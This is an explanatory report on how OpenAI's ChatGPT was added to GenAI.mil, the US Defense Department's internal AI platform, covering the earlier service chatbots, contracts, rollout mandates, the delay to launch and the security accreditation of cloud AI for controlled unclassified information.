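# ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform

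## GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's earlier AI chatbots

On 9 February 2026, the US Department of Defense announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, an internal website where the department's staff already used Google's Gemini. The department said 1.1 million people had used the site in the two months since it opened, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*. Military Times (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, both went live there on 31 August.

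The Defense Department, or Pentagon, has called itself the Department of War since 2025 under an executive order, though Congress has not changed its legal name. GenAI.mil is for all of the department's roughly 3 million uniformed, civilian and contractor staff. Anyone with a common access card, the department's identity card, can open the site from the unclassified network. The department already had popular chatbots before GenAI.mil. Several of the armed services had built or bought their own in 2024 and 2025, and much of the early argument over GenAI.mil was about what staff would lose when those tools closed.

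Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. *Army Intelligence* (Comanse, 2025), an article for an Army magazine, describes the usual training. Developers first train the model on as much written language as they can gather. Then people grade its answers to questions, and the developers adjust it towards the answers those people preferred. The model composes each answer piece by piece from patterns in language, not from a store of checked facts, so it can produce false statements. Engineers call these errors hallucinations, and they are hard to spot because they read as fluently as the rest of the answer. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first looks up relevant passages in a set of documents and adds them to the question, so the answer depends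 heavily on which documents are in the set.

A military chatbot also needs permission to handle the department's data. Much of the paperwork that staff would like help with is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which law or policy requires the government to protect. The department grades cloud services by Impact Level, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers CUI and other sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data up to Secret. The public version of ChatGPT is unsuitable for this work, so the department needed a version in a separate environment, as a defense official told Nextgov for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Some unclassified data may be off limits even on an IL5 system. Navy guidance, for instance, allows CUI on GenAI.mil but forbids personally identifiable information and health records.

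### The services' own chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to work out where such tools might be useful and what could go wrong. The military services acted on their own before the Pentagon had a common answer.

The most widely used of the early tools was NIPRGPT, which the Air Force opened in June 2024 and named after NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. Its developer, the Air Force Research Laboratory, called it an "experimental bridge" that staff could practise on while bigger commercial products went through security review. Leaders also wanted troops to have an approved tool so that they wouldn't paste sensitive material into an unapproved one. Within three months, more than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force had tried it,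 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, and by the end of 2025 the total across the whole department had reached 700,000. The Air Force never disclosed which models NIPRGPT ran on, but they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began work on CamoGPT in the fall of 2023 and first deployed it the following spring. Comanse put its users at 75,000 in August 2025. A team of three active-duty soldiers and five contractors hosted open-source models from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral rather than training its own. CamoGPT had no connection to the internet, but unlike NIPRGPT, it could run on the department's classified network, SIPRNet, as well as the unclassified one.

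Ask Sage was a commercial product that offered a single interface to many firms' models and used the models to check one another's answers. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the Air Force's chief software officer. In May 2025 the Army made Ask Sage the basis of its Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. About 19,000 people signed up in less than 45 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). The first 30 days were free, which probably helped. The CDAO then paid another $10 million to extend the Workspace for a year to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

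These user totals are hard to compare because NIPRGPT's covers everyone who used it over a year and a half, while the Workspace's counts early sign-ups. Still, NIPRGPT alone had reached more than one in five of the department's 3 million staff before GenAI.mil existed.

DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to* cites disputes over data ownership, as well as procurement, among the reasons the services did not settle on one tool. The clearest data ownership dispute was over NIPRGPT, which the Army blocked in April 2025. In Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the tool had been "great for training" but that he was not comfortable with its security, particularly for personal information and, in a couple of instances, sensitive contract data. The Air Force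 evidently was comfortable with it, but its security approval did not get the tool onto the Army's network. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), cleared for release that July, lists NIPRGPT as an IL5 system with protections for CUI, and describes independent security assessments and extensive tests by a certified team of mock attackers. The same document bars personal information from the tool altogether, so the two services may partly have been talking about different uses.

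The Air Force and the Army also disagreed about whether the military should build such tools itself. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on a system they could have sold it. Garciga had a similar view of the field as a whole, saying, "Everybody was doing a science project." He said the Army had looked at its own research efforts and concluded that it should not try to replicate what companies already offered. NIPRGPT was free for the units that used it, whereas Army offices had to pay for the Workspace after the free month.

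The smaller services used the other services' tools. In June 2025 the Coast Guard barred its members from using public chatbots for work and sent them to three government tools instead, as Murray (2025) explained in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*. One belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, the Coast Guard's parent department. The other two were CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, which the Army had blocked two months earlier.

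### Four contracts, then one website

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's central AI office chose to buy AI from private companies. On 14 July the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's had come first, in June. The often-repeated total of $800 million is the most the department could spend under the contracts, not the amount it had paid. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", which use AI tools called agents to carry out tasks with several steps. The CDAO did not yet mention a chatbot website for the whole workforce. For general use, it directed the joint headquarters to the Army's Workspace and Ask Sage.

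Five months later, on 9 December 2025, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, unveiled the department's own AI website, GenAI.mil, at a conference. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reports him saying that the department had had "very little to show in the way of AI" for five years, and that 3 million people would have it on their desktops by the end of that week. The remark is unfair to NIPRGPT, which had 700,000 users, but the earlier tools did have limited reach. Staff had to register for them and, in some cases, find the funding, and the Marine Corps had no service-wide tool.

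Gemini for Government, a version of Google's product for public agencies, was the only model on the site. Google Cloud (2025) described routine uses for it, such as summarising policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists and pulling key terms out of the documents that describe a contractor's work. The company also said it would never train its public models on the department's data. A menu on the site listed Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as coming soon.

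The launch startled staff, who switched on their computers that Tuesday to find a pop-up window with a link and the line "I want YOU to use AI." A senior Army official told DefenseScoop, for *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, that the people in his office wondered whether someone had hacked them. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), from the Pentagon's own news service, gives a similar account, in which some employees suspected a cybersecurity test. Posters soon went up around the building showing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam.

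Hegseth also sent a memo to the whole department that day. He wrote that he expected every member to log in, learn the tool and build it into their work immediately, and that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day". Earlier chatbots had been optional, and a senior Army official saw the mandate from leadership as the main difference from previous launches.

Many who received the mandate thought it lacked instruction. The Department of War had promised free training in its launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), and Lopez gave the address of an online training page the next day. Yet a little over a week later, DefenseScoop's sources said they had seen no comprehensive guide and no formal training beyond a ban on uploading personal data. Both accounts can be true, because people wanted guidance specific to their work, such as which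 documents a maintenance squadron may give a chatbot, and a page of general lessons on AI would not provide it. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said he would not touch the tool until someone told him how to use it and "in what specific workflows". Others wanted to know who could read their questions and how long the system kept them.

Michael seems to have expected the confusion and not minded it much. GovCIO Media & Research reported in *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale* that, days before the launch, he told reporters the moment was like the arrival of the first touchscreen phones, when people looked for the keyboard and did not know what to do. He argued that people had to have the tool in their hands before they could learn it. The Air Force had said something similar about NIPRGPT in 2024. But NIPRGPT was a voluntary experiment, whereas an order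 to everyone also reaches people who have never used a chatbot and, with the same lack of guidance, might not think to doubt its answers.

### Whether the new site was a step back

People who already knew the older tools complained instead that GenAI.mil could do less. "People are furious that it brings less capability than NIPRGPT," a defense official told DefenseScoop. Another official, who had followed the department's use of language models for years, thought GenAI.mil looked like a set of separate commercial products that would lock the department in. Officials also said Ask Sage and CamoGPT offered more security and more applications than GenAI.mil.

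The most specific criticism concerned retrieval. With the earlier tools, a user or unit could assemble a collection of documents, such as the current manuals for one aircraft, and have the chatbot answer from those. According to one defense official, Gemini on GenAI.mil by default also drew on stored copies of web pages. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context" and said that staff whose work needs verifiable sources do not want it. Users could switch it off, but nobody had trained them to, and a beginner would not know to look for the setting. In its launch announcement, the department had advertised the same feature as a strength, saying that checking answers against Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations".

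Both statements are too sweeping. A model that can search the web will probably answer questions about a recent event or a public regulation better than one working from memory. But someone who asks for the torque setting on a particular bolt needs the answer only from the manual, and a plausible web page could mislead them. How well the default works therefore depends on who is asking and what they ask, and neither the department's announcement nor the official's criticism included test results. For a workforce of mostly new users, the official's worry about an unexplained setting seems the stronger argument.

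Those who defended the new site mostly praised the model. A senior Army official said that Gemini's replies read more like natural language than those of other models the military had supplied, and called it "one of the better, if not the best, model we've received so far". Collen Roller, the scientist who created NIPRGPT, told GovCIO Media & Research that GenAI.mil was the next step towards a platform for the whole department and that he hoped it would make powerful commercial models easier to access. This does not contradict the complaint. If NIPRGPT ran partly on Gemini, as reported, its users missed the choice of several models and the functions around them more than they missed a cleverer model.

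The Air Force partly conceded the point in a December memo, in which its data and AI office told staff that "GenAI.mil may not meet every specific need" and that it was looking for the gaps. The office also announced that NIPRGPT would close on 31 December, months ahead of plan and three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that users would lose their chat histories and workspaces, that uploaded files would not transfer automatically, and that the Air Force had supplied no export tool. Staff with important material that existed only in NIPRGPT had to copy it out or rebuild it over the holidays.

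### The push for adoption in January

After the launch, in a memo dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and named seven "pace-setting projects", most of which concern intelligence or combat. The department published the memo three days later as its AI Acceleration Strategy. The sixth project is GenAI.mil, which is meant to put leading American models "directly in the hands" of all 3 million staff at every level of classification. The site had opened for unclassified work only.

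The memo, Department of War (2026), sets deadlines for the projects and requires each to have a single leader and report its progress monthly to the deputy secretary. The CDAO must arrange with its suppliers to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. He also ordered new contract language on the lawful use of AI, which mattered later for OpenAI's terms.

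The measurement rules mattered most for GenAI.mil. Hegseth told officials to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables" and told the CDAO to measure both how much people used the AI systems and how that use affected their missions. Decisions about which capabilities to fund and which to retire would rest mainly on those measurements. Because use is much easier to measure than effect, officials under monthly review had good reason to get people onto the site quickly, regardless of what those people did there. The rules also probably discouraged the services from keeping their own chatbots, which would have to compete for users with a site that the secretary had told everyone to open daily.

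By early February, five of the six military branches, all but the Coast Guard, had adopted GenAI.mil over their older systems, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop. But adoption meant different things in different branches.

The Navy went furthest, with a January memorandum that required the whole Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, to use GenAI.mil for any generative AI work involving CUI and gave commands until 30 April to move to it. The Marine Corps had issued its own message in January, and it mostly benefited from the change. Captain Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* that GenAI.mil was the Marines' first true service-wide tool of its kind. The Air Force and Space Force adopted the site while closing NIPRGPT.

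The Army adopted GenAI.mil but kept nearly all of its own AI tools. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop in *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026) that CamoGPT would continue as a research platform, particularly for testing agents, and that the Workspace remained open with more than 23 approved models. In January, Army users could choose from two dozen models on the Army's own platform but had only one on GenAI.mil. Some officials worried that the department was paying twice for the same thing. The Army's platform could also be seen as a fallback in case GenAI.mil did not suit everyone. The Air Force said it was still trying to arrange a fallback of its own.

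The Coast Guard is a military branch but belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so Hegseth's orders do not bind it in the same way. It was building its own assistant, Ask Hamilton, which would know the service's jargon, answer from its documents and eventually fill in its forms. Its personnel could also use GenAI.mil. *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), a message to all Coast Guard personnel, told them so eight days after the launch. In July 2026 MyCG, the Coast Guard's news site, still listed Ask Hamilton as "coming soon" and recommended Gemini on GenAI.mil for deep research.

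## From the February announcement to the August launch

When most of the military branches moved to GenAI.mil in January, Gemini was the only model available there. The site had listed ChatGPT as "coming soon" since December. On 9 February the department and OpenAI each published an announcement about it, and some reporters took the news to mean that ChatGPT had arrived or was just arriving, but staff could not use it for another 203 days.

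### What the two texts promised

Only four sentences of the Department of War's three-paragraph press release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, concern ChatGPT. The department announced a partnership to integrate ChatGPT into the site and promised to make OpenAI's models "readily available to all 3 million Department personnel". Most of the rest is praise for GenAI.mil, which had passed a million unique users and, according to the department, had not been down once since it opened. The department also claimed, without offering evidence, that the site was already speeding up operations and improving its users' decisions. It did not name any task that ChatGPT would do or the kind of data it could handle.

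OpenAI was more specific. In OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the company said it would deploy a custom version for the department's unclassified work, with safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", a phrase that later became contentious. It listed the work it had in mind:

- summarising and analysing policy and guidance
- drafting and reviewing procurement and contracting documents
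- writing internal reports and compliance checklists
- supporting research, planning and administration more generally

The list is close to the one Google had given for Gemini two months earlier.

Neither text gives a launch date. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* noted this on the day of the announcement and reported that the department's release did not address data leakage or the risk of factual errors.

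OpenAI wrote that data on GenAI.mil would stay in the government's environment and that the company would not use it to train its public or commercial models. Pentagon security officials had worried about this early on, since companies often store what people type into commercial chatbots and train on it. OpenAI's promise about training doesn't prevent leaks inside the department, such as when someone uploads a file that the rules bar from the site or shares one with colleagues who have no right to see it.

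OpenAI said almost nothing about factual errors. It mentioned safeguards to promote "robustness and reliability", but gave no error rate and didn't advise users to check the answers. Gemini on GenAI.mil did come with a reminder to double-check everything, according to Lopez's account of the December launch. The omission matters given the tasks OpenAI listed. If a chatbot summarises a long policy and leaves out an exception, the summary still reads well, and users can only notice the gap by reading the policy, which the summary was supposed to spare them. A compliance checklist with one item missing has the same problem.

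### Reports that had ChatGPT and Grok live too early

OpenAI's post probably caused some of the confusion about what was available. The company wrote that it "will deploy" its custom version, but wrote in the next sentence that the system "runs" in an authorised government cloud. Further down, it referred to "the models deployed on GenAI.mil". It also described itself as joining "the other frontier AI labs" on the site, when Google was the only one there.

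Breaking Defense reported that GenAI.mil had added Grok three days before Christmas and "is now deploying ChatGPT". It wrongly concluded that, of the four companies with contracts, only Anthropic had a model that was "not yet available" on the site; Gemini was the only one available. The Pentagon had signed an agreement in December to bring xAI's Grok to the site, but Nextgov noted on the morning of 31 August that it had not been formally deployed.

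The mistake lasted into the summer. In mid-June, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July* (Edwards, 2026) correctly described ChatGPT as still to come but said the department had already added xAI to the site. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a July article for the same trade site, repeated the claim about xAI. It also listed OpenAI among the companies whose tools GenAI.mil "already hosts" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the grades for classified data, but a few paragraphs later described ChatGPT as "scheduled to join". The most likely explanation is confusion with separate agreements for classified networks, such as one OpenAI announced in March.

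Other reporters correctly described ChatGPT's integration as still to come. On 23 April DefenseScoop (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had "announced plans" to integrate ChatGPT and Grok, and on 12 June it still described both as "set to be integrated". After the launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, confirmed that the site had originally offered only Gemini.

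For this reason, almost none of the figures about GenAI.mil from before September are evidence about ChatGPT. The roughly one million people the department counted in February had used Gemini, and staff must also have used Gemini to build the 100,000 agents that officials were citing by April.

### From February to the end of August

Work on a version of ChatGPT that could handle CUI began in February, according to Nextgov, so it had barely started at the time of the announcement. Months of security testing followed.

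The first public forecast of the launch came on 16 June, when Mohammed Husain, OpenAI's strategic delivery lead for cyber, told a conference in Virginia, "I think we're going live extremely soon", and said he was looking forward to a broader announcement in early July. Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) gave early July as the launch date, as did most other reports, but Husain had attached that date to the announcement and said only "extremely soon" for the launch. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* also quotes him as expecting the debut in "the coming weeks", with OpenAI still working on it with the CDAO. By any reading, he expected ChatGPT to be on the site well before the end of August.

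Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* describes the July launch as "pending certification" for CUI and IL5, a condition that most of the coverage left out. If that is correct, the most important approval was still outstanding two or three weeks before the expected date.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was vaguer when he spoke at an Amazon conference in Washington on 30 June. He said the department was looking forward to "getting new models on to GenAI.mil" and was considering higher classification levels for the site. Kelley (2026) reported the speech on 2 July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In the remarks Edwards quotes, Stanley did not mention ChatGPT or give a date. He may have been leaving the news to the press office, or he may have already known that the launch would not happen in early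 July.

ChatGPT Mil finally opened on Monday 31 August, on the same day as Grok and about eight weeks after early July.

### A premature announcement or a normal wait

ChatGPT launched 203 days after it was announced, whereas the Department of War announced Gemini and opened it to staff on the same day, 9 December. The difference mostly reflects when officials chose to announce each model, since they prepared Gemini before anyone outside had heard of GenAI.mil.

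It is fairer to compare how long the work took, although the dates are rough. Google's contract with the CDAO was announced on 14 July 2025, 148 days before Gemini went live. ChatGPT took between 184 and 211 days, depending on when in February the work began. If Google started on the day its contract was announced, ChatGPT took about five to nine weeks longer. Google may have started earlier or later, because the contract covered much more than a chatbot, but a difference of weeks still seems much more plausible than one of seven months.

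Officials' accounts of the process also suggest that the seven-month wait was not unusual. A former defense official who had worked on such tests called preparing a model for GenAI.mil "arduous". In addition to the security checks, the team has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask it. In his June speech, Stanley said that authorisation to operate can take up to two years, by which time the software may be out of date. That is the upper limit for software of all kinds, so it does not show that ChatGPT's approval was quick.

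The rollout was slow, though, compared with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. The routine length of security reviews doesn't explain why OpenAI's mid-June forecast was so far off, since most of the work should have been done by then. A test may have turned up a problem, computing capacity may have been short, or the department may have wanted to launch ChatGPT and Grok together. Neither the department nor OpenAI appears to have publicly explained the delay.

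Both readings are probably right. The wait was about as long as one should expect for a new system that handles sensitive data, but the announcement was still premature. In February the department had nothing for staff to try, and work had only just begun. It had kept quiet about Gemini until that product was ready. A sentence saying that ChatGPT still needed security approval and would take some months would have prevented most of the misreporting. But that sentence would have fit awkwardly in a release about "rapid expansion", issued a month after Hegseth had made adoption a measure of success.

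In February, officials said they had "today announced a partnership". In the August launch release, however, the Department of War called the opening of ChatGPT Mil the "adoption phase" of a partnership established in 2025, presumably meaning the contract that OpenAI won that June. ChatGPT reached the site more than 14 months after that contract.

### ChatGPT Mil as launched

The August release gives more detail than the February one. It names the product, states its accreditation for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5 (IL5), and describes the "core experience" as chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. More features were to follow "over time", but the department did not list them or give dates.

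Users can ask questions and upload documents for the model to work on, as in the public ChatGPT. A project keeps the files and conversations for one piece of work together, which is useful when the work lasts for months. A custom GPT is a version of the chatbot that someone sets up with instructions and reference material for a particular job, so that they don't have to explain the job each time. In DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, a person familiar with the work at OpenAI suggested filling out travel forms and responding to contracting opportunities as examples of repeatable tasks.

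Projects and custom GPTs partly replace the document collections that users of the older chatbots missed in December. But neither the release nor OpenAI's source promised that answers would come only from the documents a user supplies.

The same source described an "Offline Search capability" that gives detailed citations and can be refreshed as new information appears. The name suggests that ChatGPT Mil searches a stored collection instead of the live web, although the source did not explain what the collection contains or how often it is refreshed. This sounds a lot like the stored web pages that drew complaints about Gemini in December. The citations help because users can open a source and check whether it supports the answer, but people who turned to the chatbot to save time may well not do so.

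Officials had plenty of suggestions for what to do with it, nearly all of them paperwork. The department named planning, policy, logistics and administration. Someone familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and that much of it is routine, document-heavy work in personnel, logistics and contracting. An OpenAI official gave Nextgov more concrete ideas:

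- Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, could use it to plan disaster response with the federal emergency agency, FEMA.
- The Joint Staff's logistics directorate could simplify its documentation.
- Logisticians at the combatant commands could reconcile supply and maintenance updates, or draft transport requirements.

These were a supplier's ideas on launch day, before the workforce had used the product. Officials from both sides told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is a poor fit for fighting because it needs a good connection and a lot of computing power.

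Gemini could already do most of the jobs on these lists, so the better argument for adding ChatGPT was choice. A defense official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and for collecting material from particular sources, and ChatGPT for "more, like, text-based work", and that people should be able to pick whichever they prefer for a task. This is one person's preference rather than a test result, but it is a reasonable way to choose between chatbots. Another official told DefenseScoop that the department wanted to avoid dependence on a single supplier, which critics had feared in December.

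Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, also suggests that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion". This could catch some errors, since a user who gets two different figures for the same allowance knows to look it up. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. As Lopez describes GenAI.mil, users also have to request each extra opinion themselves, which Ask Sage's users did not have to do. Lopez also reports that the department offered free training for each of the three tools, both live and on demand, so newcomers in August had more guidance than those in December.

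### Which OpenAI model it runs

At launch, ChatGPT Mil ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. An OpenAI source told DefenseScoop that staff would "soon" be able to use GPT-5.6 Terra, which the source called the company's latest and most advanced model.

The description "most advanced" was generous. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in three versions on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes Sol as the most powerful, Luna as built for speed, and Terra as a compromise between them for everyday work. DefenseScoop gives the launch version as "5.4 Terra", which is probably a mistake, since other reports call the older model GPT-5.4 or ChatGPT 5.4.

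The department launched ChatGPT with a model that OpenAI had already replaced. The newer model, GPT-5.6, had been out for 53 days, longer than the 30 that Hegseth's strategy allowed. The difference between the two versions may not matter much for summarising a regulation or drafting a memo, but the delay shows how hard the 30-day target is to meet, even for a company that already has a contract and a product close to approval.

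AWS (2026) had made GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna available on its government cloud on 24 August, a week before the launch. ChatGPT Mil could not necessarily just switch to them, because it may not run on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI has said only that it runs on "authorized government cloud infrastructure". Neither OpenAI nor the department seems to have announced since then that ChatGPT Mil has switched.

There is also no public record of new features since September. The fullest update came at a conference on 22 September, where officials discussed the platform as a whole (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department would put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. Harper mentions no change to ChatGPT Mil.

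Stanley warned about computing power at the same conference. "We don't have the capacity," he said, adding that the whole industry had the same problem. He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job to reduce running costs. In June, Husain had predicted that users would want more and more tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and suppliers use to measure their work, and that agencies would start to ask what each completed task costs. A mid-range model such as GPT-5.6 Terra is easier to justify than the most powerful one if up to 3 million people may use it, mostly for paperwork, though neither man was explaining the choice of Terra.

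## How a commercial chatbot is cleared for sensitive data

Before staff could put controlled unclassified information (CUI) into ChatGPT Mil, the product had to reach Impact Level 5 (IL5), which took up much of the wait between February and August. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) vets the cloud services that connect to the department's networks. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out what any supplier must do. The assessment of OpenAI's product is not public, because DISA keeps assessments of services built only for the department in a catalogue that requires a department identity card. Outsiders can therefore read the requirements, but they have only the department's word that ChatGPT Mil met them, in a single line of the August release that describes it as "accredited".

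### A separate place to run the model

At IL5, a supplier may use only a cloud reserved for the federal government or for the department alone. DISA's rules let federal agencies share machines if software keeps their data apart, but those machines must be physically separate from everyone else's. The data must stay under US jurisdiction. DISA marked this part of the guide as under review, so the details may have changed since January 2025. The principle of separation evidently still applied to ChatGPT Mil, which engineers built apart from the commercial service.

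Separation makes it harder to find computing capacity. When OpenAI's commercial service is busy, the company can in principle shift work to any data centre with room. But ChatGPT Mil can run only on machines that meet the IL5 rules, and someone has to reserve enough of them for a workforce of 3 million. This probably makes the shortage Stanley complained about in September worse in government clouds.

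The supplier also has to identify each user. At IL5, every user must log in with the common access card, whereas at the lowest level only administrators must use it. But the card only proves who someone is, not which documents they may see. For example, some CUI may go to federal employees but not to contractors, and GenAI.mil serves both. The former defense official who described the preparation to Nextgov mentioned keeping track of users' "unique security conditions", which probably refers to differences like this. If an employee builds a custom GPT from restricted documents and shares it, the software has to check each colleague's access rights, or the GPT could reveal information they aren't allowed to see. OpenAI and the department did not explain in their announcements how ChatGPT Mil does this.

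Finally, engineers have to connect the new environment to the department's network. A commercial cloud outside the department's premises connects through a guarded gateway, which lets the service answer requests from inside the network but blocks nearly all traffic the service starts itself. DISA also requires the service to keep working if the department cuts its internet connection during a conflict. This may be partly why Gemini and ChatGPT Mil reportedly search stored collections rather than the live web.

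### Two approvals

Some part of the department has to sponsor a product for IL5. An accredited outside assessor then checks the product against a long list of security controls. Much of the list comes from FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for the whole federal government, and the department adds its own controls. DISA's staff validate the assessor's report and write up the overall risk, and its authorising official decides whether to grant a provisional authorisation. A service with this authorisation counts as secure enough to host data at the stated Impact Level.

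A provisional authorisation covers one product, not everything its maker sells. A product that runs on another company's cloud needs its own authorisation, even if the cloud already has one. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, DISA's IL5 approval applies to particular Google Cloud products, and customers must use a set of controls called Assured Workloads and buy one of two support plans. OpenAI has not named the cloud that ChatGPT Mil runs on, so outsiders cannot look up that cloud's terms.

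Even then, nobody may use the service for real work until the authorising official for the office that wants it has considered the risk to the particular information involved and accepted it by signing an authorisation to operate. If that official belongs to one military service, the authorisation applies only there, which helps explain why the Air Force's approval of NIPRGPT didn't get it onto the Army's network. For a product meant for everyone, the department can issue a single enterprise authorisation that all its components may rely on. GenAI.mil presumably has one, although the department did not mention it in the launch release.

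A product can spend a long time between these approvals. In a 2025 list of cloud services on the DoD Cyber Exchange, the department's public cybersecurity site, DocuSign has a provisional authorisation, while other products have only an interim authority to test and are labelled "Not Authorized for Operational Use". ChatGPT Mil may well have had this interim status for part of the spring and summer.

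The department's wording makes it hard to tell which approvals it means. It called the tools on GenAI.mil "certified" in December and ChatGPT Mil "accredited" in August, but DISA uses neither term for either approval. Since May 2026, FedRAMP has called its own approvals certifications to avoid confusion with an agency's authorisation to operate, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. FedRAMP also plans, by the end of 2028, to retire authorisations granted under its older rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, so DISA will probably have to rework an IL5 standard that was built on them.

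### What the National Security Agency tests

The former official told Nextgov that a model has to satisfy the National Security Agency (NSA) as well as DISA. DISA builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

The NSA review in DISA's guide is much narrower and concerns key management, meaning the systems that create, store and delete encryption keys. NSA staff study the design, look for weaknesses in the web pages that control access, and check whether a flaw elsewhere in the cloud could expose the keys. They prefer to test the system directly but will accept the supplier's statement where they can't. The review takes at least three months. ChatGPT Mil might not have needed a new review if it uses a key service that the NSA had already approved. If it did need one, the review would account for nearly half the time between February and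 the launch.

A published procedure covers the NSA's review of encryption keys, but the only source for the wider testing is one anonymous person's description of how such tests usually go. The account is plausible, since a system for 3 million staff is an obvious target, but it doesn't cover what the NSA tried against ChatGPT Mil or what it found.

After approval, the supplier must scan for weaknesses every month, undergo an assessment every year, and fix serious flaws within 30 days and moderate ones within 90. It must also give 30 days' notice of any significant change, which DISA defines as one likely to affect the system's security. It isn't clear whether replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Terra would count. If it does, the notice period alone would use up the 30 days Hegseth allowed for deploying a new model, unless OpenAI gave notice before releasing the model to the public.

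### One prompt, from the keyboard to storage

Suppose a civilian at a supply depot logs in with her card, pastes a CUI-marked list of late aircraft parts into ChatGPT Mil, and asks it to summarise the list for her commander. If the service runs in a commercial data centre, her prompt passes through the gateway to machines that only federal customers use. This description of the route is based on DISA's rules because OpenAI has not described its own in any detail.

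Encryption protects her list in transit and in storage, but the computer has to decrypt the list before the model can read it. During those seconds, the list is in the computer's memory as ordinary text, and its safety depends on who else can get into the computer.

The system keeps the conversation so that the user can return to it. DISA expects the supplier to encrypt stored data with keys that only the department controls, which would stop the supplier's staff from reading the files on their own. But if a product can't work this way, the office using it may analyse the risk and accept it. The department has not announced which arrangement ChatGPT Mil uses. This matters because whoever controls the keys largely controls who can read the chats.

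DISA's rules allow some of the supplier's employees to see customers' data. Anyone at the company with access to an IL5 system must be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Employees need a moderate background check, or a stricter one if they can reach customers' data.

The depot employee's employer is more likely to read her prompt. The department monitors users' activity to catch insiders who leak or steal information, and DISA's rules require suppliers to support this. Investigators can also have an office's data set aside and examine it without the supplier taking part. A reservist warned in DefenseScoop that users should not assume their questions were private, which is probably right, at least with respect to the department.

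Under DISA's rules, the department owns everything its staff type or upload, but the supplier by default owns the logs it creates about the service, such as who logged in, how much they used it and whether anything looked like an attack. The contract determines how much of this the supplier shares. Logs can be revealing even without the text of the chats, for instance if one headquarters suddenly becomes busy at three in the morning.

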